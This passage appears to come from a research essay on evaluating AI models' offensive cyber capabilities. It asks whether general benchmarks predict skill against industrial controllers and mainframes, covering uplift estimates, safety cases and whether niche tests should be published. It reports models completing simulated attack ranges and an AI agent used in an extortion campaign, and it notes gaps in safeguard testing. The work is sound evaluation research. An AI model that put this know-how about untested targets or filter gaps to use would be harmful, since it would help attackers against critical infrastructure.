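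2. A model that doesn't know a system can learn it on the spot, from manuals and from the feedback its tools give.
3. Most attacks on unusual systems begin in ordinary IT, which evaluators already test.

If these premises all hold, gaps in coverage matter little. Evidence supports each one, but together they give much stronger grounds for concluding that a strong model is dangerous nearly everywhere than that a weaker one is safe.

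### Abilities that rise together

Models that score well on one published benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between those from the same category (0.79).

Researchers use factor analysis to find how few underlying abilities could account for such correlations, and they usually find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put the figure at 90%, but covered only 19 models and five benchmarks.

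In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) ran the test closest to a safety evaluator's problem. Zhu collected scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations (one model can appear several times, with different reasoning settings). Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and a three-factor summary raised this only slightly, to 81%.

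None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks is a hacking test, so they don't show whether skill with industrial controllers behaves like skill at office work. If it did, a developer could skip testing the controllers and lose little. Each hidden benchmark also closely resembled some of the other 11, since three of them imitated similar work. A type of system that nobody tests has no similar benchmarks. Zhu acknowledges that a benchmark for an ability the others don't represent needs some outside check.

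Scores on benchmarks left out of an analysis can follow quite a different pattern from scores on those in it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, the set of short Python exercises, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that wasn't among the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure. One weak correlation doesn't refute a general factor, but skill at hacking mainframes could also turn out to be weakly correlated with other benchmark scores.

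Mixing old and new models also inflates the correlations, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error includes no fall at all. Safety evaluators mostly compare a new model with others from the same few months, and the correlations among those models may well be weaker than the published figures.

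Even a correlation of 0.73 leaves a lot of room for surprises. Suppose it holds between a general hacking score and an industrial one, and both follow a bell curve. The general score then accounts for 0.73², or 53%, of the variation in the industrial score. The chance that the better of two randomly chosen models on one test is also better on the other is:

P(same order) = ½ + arcsin(0.73) ÷ π ≈ 0.76

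So about one pair in four would swap places. Two models with similar general scores would swap more often than that.

There may also be a second, smaller pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a component, only borderline significant, that distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. If it's real, general scores could be too high for some industrial tasks and too low for others, because operating a device over a network is agentic work and reading a ladder diagram off a screen depends partly on vision.

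### A ranking that reversed

In one small comparison of two models, exploit scores did not predict which would do better on Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network. According to the Opus 5 system card, Mythos 5 beat Opus 5 on the exploit suites, but the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 completed more Cooling Tower steps on average.

Differences between Anthropic's methods and the institute's can't fully explain this, because the two models' order also changed between the institute's own ranges. On Doing Life, a corporate network with basic defences, Opus 5's best attempt got one step further than Mythos 5's, but Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average. On The Last Ones, the easier corporate network, the two did about equally well.

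The reversal could have several causes. The exploit suites test skill at turning a memory error into control of a program. The institute instead builds its ranges around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and thoroughness may matter more there. Opus 5's lead on Cooling Tower may have come entirely from the office part of the network. The institute also tested early checkpoints of Opus 5, and checkpoints can differ a lot, as AISI found with Mythos Preview.

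It could also have been luck. The institute hasn't published the averages or the number of attempts behind them. Suppose each model made ten attempts, and the number of steps completed varied from attempt to attempt with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be:

1.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.67 steps

Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the gap were more than about 1.3 steps on a seven-step range, and the real gap may be smaller. The institute judged that Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview performed similarly on its cyber evaluations as a whole.

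The reversal is compatible with a strong general factor, a separate industrial skill, or no real difference between the models. It is a good reason to run more attempts, but not to dismiss general scores. It also doesn't support inferring industrial skill from those scores, and the two system cards contain no other industrial results.

### Learning a system on the spot

Without help, models do very badly in programming languages that barely appear in their training data. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models on short programming tasks in nine languages. The average success rate was 79% in Python and Java, 62% in five less common languages, and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that the models could have been trained on almost no code in them. On the hardest set of tasks, no model scored much above 1% in either Gleam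 or MoonBit. The researchers chose these two to stand in for the proprietary languages that companies create for their own use, in which outsiders can't test models.

The models did better in Lua than in R, although GitHub holds nearly twice as many R projects, so the amount of public code wasn't the only factor. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python explains the difference. By that reasoning, a model should do much better in Structured Text, which resembles Pascal, than in ladder diagrams, which resemble no common programming language.

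These models, including GPT-4o, were old and had to write each program in one go. Models do far better when they can look up information and test their code. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a programming language that Huawei released in 2024. The models could search the official manual, run pieces of code and revise their answers for up to 15 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 45% to 82%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 3% to 63%. Running code was a large part of this improvement. Qwen3-Max solved 74% of the tasks with the full set of tools and 54% without the means to check its work.

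The most striking results come from languages invented as jokes or puzzles, such as Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 short problems that the best of them solved perfectly in Python. No model solved more than about 11% in any of the invented languages, even with documentation and up to five rounds of feedback. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then let models work on the same problems as agents, each with its own workspace, unlimited code runs and three official submissions per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.4 solved in each study.

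| Language | Up to five rounds of feedback | Agent with a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 often avoided writing in the unfamiliar language. For Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, it wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, and it reused parts of those programs across problems. When the researchers banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems it solved fell from 79 to 29.

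This strongly supports the idea that a leading model can learn a niche system while working with it. A tester who had stopped after five rounds of feedback would have concluded that GPT-5.4, which is now several releases behind, couldn't write Whitespace.

In the same study, though, the usual coding tests were a poor guide to which models could teach themselves an unfamiliar system. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 83.9% and 84.1% on LiveCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming, but averaged 11% and 99.7% on the four odd languages. Scores for the six agents spanned 6.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair, and 88.4 points on the odd languages. The rank correlation between those two sets of scores is 0.6, a very rough figure because it is based on only six agents.

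Weaker models can also catch up if someone else supplies the tools. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 written advice based on a stronger model's method, and its score in Brainfuck stayed at 12 problems out of 80. When they added a small library of working helper code, it solved 64. The weakest Claude model in the study, Haiku 4.5, solved only seven even with the library. On substation tasks, CritBench's purpose-built tools had a similar effect to the library.

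More training on popular languages won't necessarily make a model as good at less common ones. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on competition problems in one language, then tested it in Go, PHP or Ruby. Training in the test language helped consistently, while training in a different language helped only a little and sometimes made the model worse.

Another reason for caution in applying these results to factories and banks is that Cangjie and Whitespace have public documentation and free software that runs them, and mistakes do no harm. The manual for an old controller may exist only in a vendor's archive, and a failed experiment can destroy the device, as Claude did in Forescout's trial. A controller may also accept a wrong command without returning an error, so the model can't learn from the mistake. How much a model can learn during an attack therefore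 depends heavily on whether the attacker has something to practise on, such as a second-hand controller or a trial copy of SAP. A test that provides no practice equipment measures the danger from an attacker who has none.

### Starting in ordinary IT

The claim about ordinary IT rests on sound logic. If an attacker has to get through the office network to reach the plant, the whole attack can't succeed more often than that step does. A model that gets through office networks 5% of the time can disrupt a plant behind one at most 5% of the time, however good it is with controllers. A weak result on office networks is therefore reassuring even without an industrial test.

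For the strongest models, the same limit is now almost useless. Opus 5 finished the institute's easier corporate range in eight of ten attempts, so its IT skill would allow a success rate of up to about 80% against a similarly undefended network with a plant behind it. Its true rate could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how well it handles the industrial part, which nobody has tested separately. Progress in ordinary hacking has made industrial tests more necessary, because models that used to fail in the IT part, before reaching the plant, now often get through it.

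The change can be quick. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had got stuck on the IT part of Cooling Tower. A newer checkpoint finished the range a month later, so an evaluator could have relied on the IT barrier for only about four weeks.

Some attackers skip the office network. The people who disrupted American water utilities in July 2026 reached the controllers directly over the internet. An employee or a maintenance contractor may already have access to the plant. A bank clerk who misuses a legitimate account doesn't have to break into anything, but lacks knowledge of which records to change and which checks would detect the change. The published cases are too few to show what share of attacks go through the office network, so saying that most do is only a reasonable guess about outsiders.

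### How an average hides a niche

A test suite's overall score barely reflects skill on industrial tasks if the suite includes only a few of them. Suppose a suite has 200 equally weighted tasks, four of them industrial. One model solves 120 tasks, none of them industrial, and scores 60%. Its successor solves the same 120 plus all four industrial tasks, and scores 62%.

If the 200 tasks are a sample of all the hacking tasks somebody might have written, the standard error of a 60% score is:

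√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The model has gone from no industrial skill to a perfect record, but the published score has changed by less than its margin of error. A sensible reader would attribute the change in score to chance. If the successor had also failed four web tasks that the earlier model passed, the score wouldn't have changed at all.

The developer could see the change by comparing the two models task by task, since four failures out of four are very unlikely to become four successes by luck. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer publishes results by category. Even then, four tasks are too few to rule out substantial skill. By the calculation used for Cooling Tower, a model that fails all four could still have a true success rate of up to 60% on similar tasks. If it fails 20 out of 20 industrial tasks, the upper limit falls to about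 17%. So a suite needs a few dozen niche tasks, reported separately, before a low score on them is good evidence that a model lacks the skill.

### Is uplift largest where experts are scarcest?

Hardly anyone can operate a substation relay or find their way around a mainframe, so a model that can do these things would give nearly everyone an ability they lack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that an attack's complexity is no longer tied to the attacker's sophistication when AI can supply "instant expertise". They cite a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month.

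However, that criminal attacked ordinary corporate networks, where expertise was most of what an attacker needed. A physical attack has other requirements. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder that has to reach a gate. Attackers already have some resources, such as money, equipment, access or staff, and a model can add only certain kinds. An attacker who lacks a resource the model can't provide still falls short.

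A rough formula shows how much this matters:

P(success) = P(access) × P(operating the equipment) × P(producing the intended physical effect)

The table applies it to three invented attackers. In each case, the model improves only the middle term.

| Attacker | Access | Operating the equipment, without → with the model | Physical effect | Success, without → with | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
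| Outsider with no experience | 10% | 5% → 80% | 20% | 0.1% → 1.6% | 1.5 points |
| Plant employee who can't program controllers | 100% | 5% → 80% | 90% | 4.5% → 72% | 67.5 points |
| Specialist team | 50% | 90% → 95% | 90% | 40.5% → 42.8% | 2.3 points |

The outsider and the employee get the same help with the equipment, but the employee gains 45 times as much from it. Large uplift requires expertise to be scarce, but that isn't enough by itself. Uplift is largest for people who lack expertise but have nearly everything else.

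A fair objection is that real models don't improve only one term. If the same model also raised the outsider's chance of access to 60% and of producing the right effect to 40%, the outsider's success rate would go from 0.1% to about 19%. Better access would come from the model's general hacking skill, which existing tests measure reasonably well. It is much less clear whether models can teach an outsider enough about a particular chemical or electrical process to produce the right effect. The malware aimed at Israeli desalination plants relied on invented details about such a process.

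Experience with phishing is another reason not to assume that new abilities lead to new attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that models had been able to write convincing fraudulent emails since late 2022, yet the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. They think the difficulty of writing emails probably never held criminals back, though slow adoption could also explain the figures. Phishing reports did fall sharply when a provider of free web addresses closed down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that evaluators should ask not only whether a model can do a task, but also whether it makes attacks cheaper, easier to repeat on many victims, or possible for new kinds of people.

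AI help with a rare controller in an old industrial system lets new people attempt an attack, but it doesn't help them repeat the attack widely if only a few plants use that controller. Common controllers are a bigger worry for widely repeated attacks, and they are also the easiest for testers to buy.

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

A tester needs only one convincing success to show that a model is dangerous. Once GPT-6 Astra had broken into a browser and an operating system, a test on a mainframe couldn't have changed OpenAI's decision.

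A tester who wants to show that a model is *not* dangerous has to cover every route that matters. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such an argument would require. The developer first lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur using the model to find flaws in critical national infrastructure. It concentrates on the easiest combinations, assuming that a model that can't help with those can't help with harder ones. It then picks test tasks for each combination and shows that the tasks are representative and that the model fails them under good testing conditions.

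Any of these steps can go wrong, and choosing the easiest combinations is especially error-prone here. A model that can break V8, Chrome's well-defended JavaScript engine, can probably break many other things, so V8 is an excellent target for showing that a model is dangerous. Failure on a hard target like V8 is poor evidence that a model is not dangerous, because the model might still be quite capable of helping someone misuse an internet-connected controller with a default password. The water utility attacks suggest that some industrial targets are easy.

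The more kinds of system a model could attack, the harder it is to be confident that it is harmless on all of them. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that its model is harmless on each of ten kinds of system. If the ten judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Correlation between the model's abilities on different systems makes that chance higher, because the judgements then tend to be right or wrong together. But the chance can't exceed 95%, and nobody knows how strong the correlation is for systems that no one has tested.

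Some capability thresholds explicitly mention critical infrastructure. In the company policies compared by Jackson and colleagues, Microsoft's High level covers meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks "including on critical infrastructure", and the policy of the AI company Magic refers to the cost of breaking such infrastructure. Browser tests alone can't show that a model is below a threshold like this.

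Once a model is over a threshold, its safeguards may cover untested systems too. Anthropic's filters block categories of activity, such as looking for flaws in compiled programs, and don't require measuring the model's skill with each target. But somebody has to check that the filters detect harmful requests about unusual equipment. Anthropic's automated test of Opus 5's safeguards covered ransomware, data theft, remote control of infected machines, self-replication and attacks on well-known flaws in common software. The published examples from that test include no industrial controller or mainframe.

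Gaps in test coverage matter most for models that developers judge safe, because those models get weaker safeguards or none. Open-weight models are the extreme case. Goemans and colleagues note that because a developer can't withdraw them, the argument for their safety may need more foresight from the start. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release with open weights, included no industrial system.

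The evaluator of an open-weight model also has to consider what others could add to it later. Giagnorio and colleagues took an open model that could solve almost none of the hardest tasks in their two new languages and trained it further on the little public code available. They then restored its ability to follow instructions by copying the relevant changes from a sister model. Its success rate rose above 25%, at modest cost. COBOL-Coder improved even more with synthetic examples. A fair test of such a model would therefore include some extra training in the relevant niche, plus the best tools an attacker could plausibly get. As far as published assessments show, nobody has run such a test for industrial or mainframe hacking.

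### Should niche tests be public?

The best argument for publishing niche tests is that other people can find mistakes in them. PLC engineers could find the faulty answer checks in the Agents4PLC benchmark only because its tasks were available. Niche subjects have few specialists who could catch such errors, and keeping a test private reduces that number further.

Public tests would also let outsiders settle much of the argument about whether skill on untested systems can be inferred. Zhu proposes checking whether a new benchmark forms its own factor once the effect of release date is removed, and how well other benchmarks predict its scores. Both checks need scores from many models. Running 30 models through CritBench would cost about $72 if each cost as much as GPT-5.1. If general scores predicted the results well, developers would have a justification for leaving substations out, which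 currently rests on an assumption.

A niche test can itself contain dangerous material. A realistic task may include a working attack, a real flaw or a tool that handles an obscure protocol. Evidence from CritBench and from tests in unusual programming languages indicates that ready-made tools help weaker models a great deal. If a flaw becomes public, plant owners may need years to fix it. Public tasks also end up in training data, which makes later scores hard to interpret. A developer that trains its models to do well on a public industrial benchmark could also make them better at attacking industrial systems.

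Publishing the scores carries a smaller risk. Attackers could use a ranking to choose which model to try, but they could also work that out with a few hours of experiments. Plant owners and regulators would learn something from the ranking that they mostly can't find out on their own.

CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for auditors to judge a test, but not instructions that would enable misuse. For old and industrial systems, that could mean publishing the kinds of equipment, the number of tasks and attempts, the tools the model had and a separate score for each category, while government institutes hold the tasks themselves. Exam questions and exercises in reading harmless programs could be fully public. The case for secrecy is strongest for attack tools and tasks on real devices. Outsiders would then have to trust the institutes' graders, so at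 least one independent team of industrial engineers should be able to inspect those graders.
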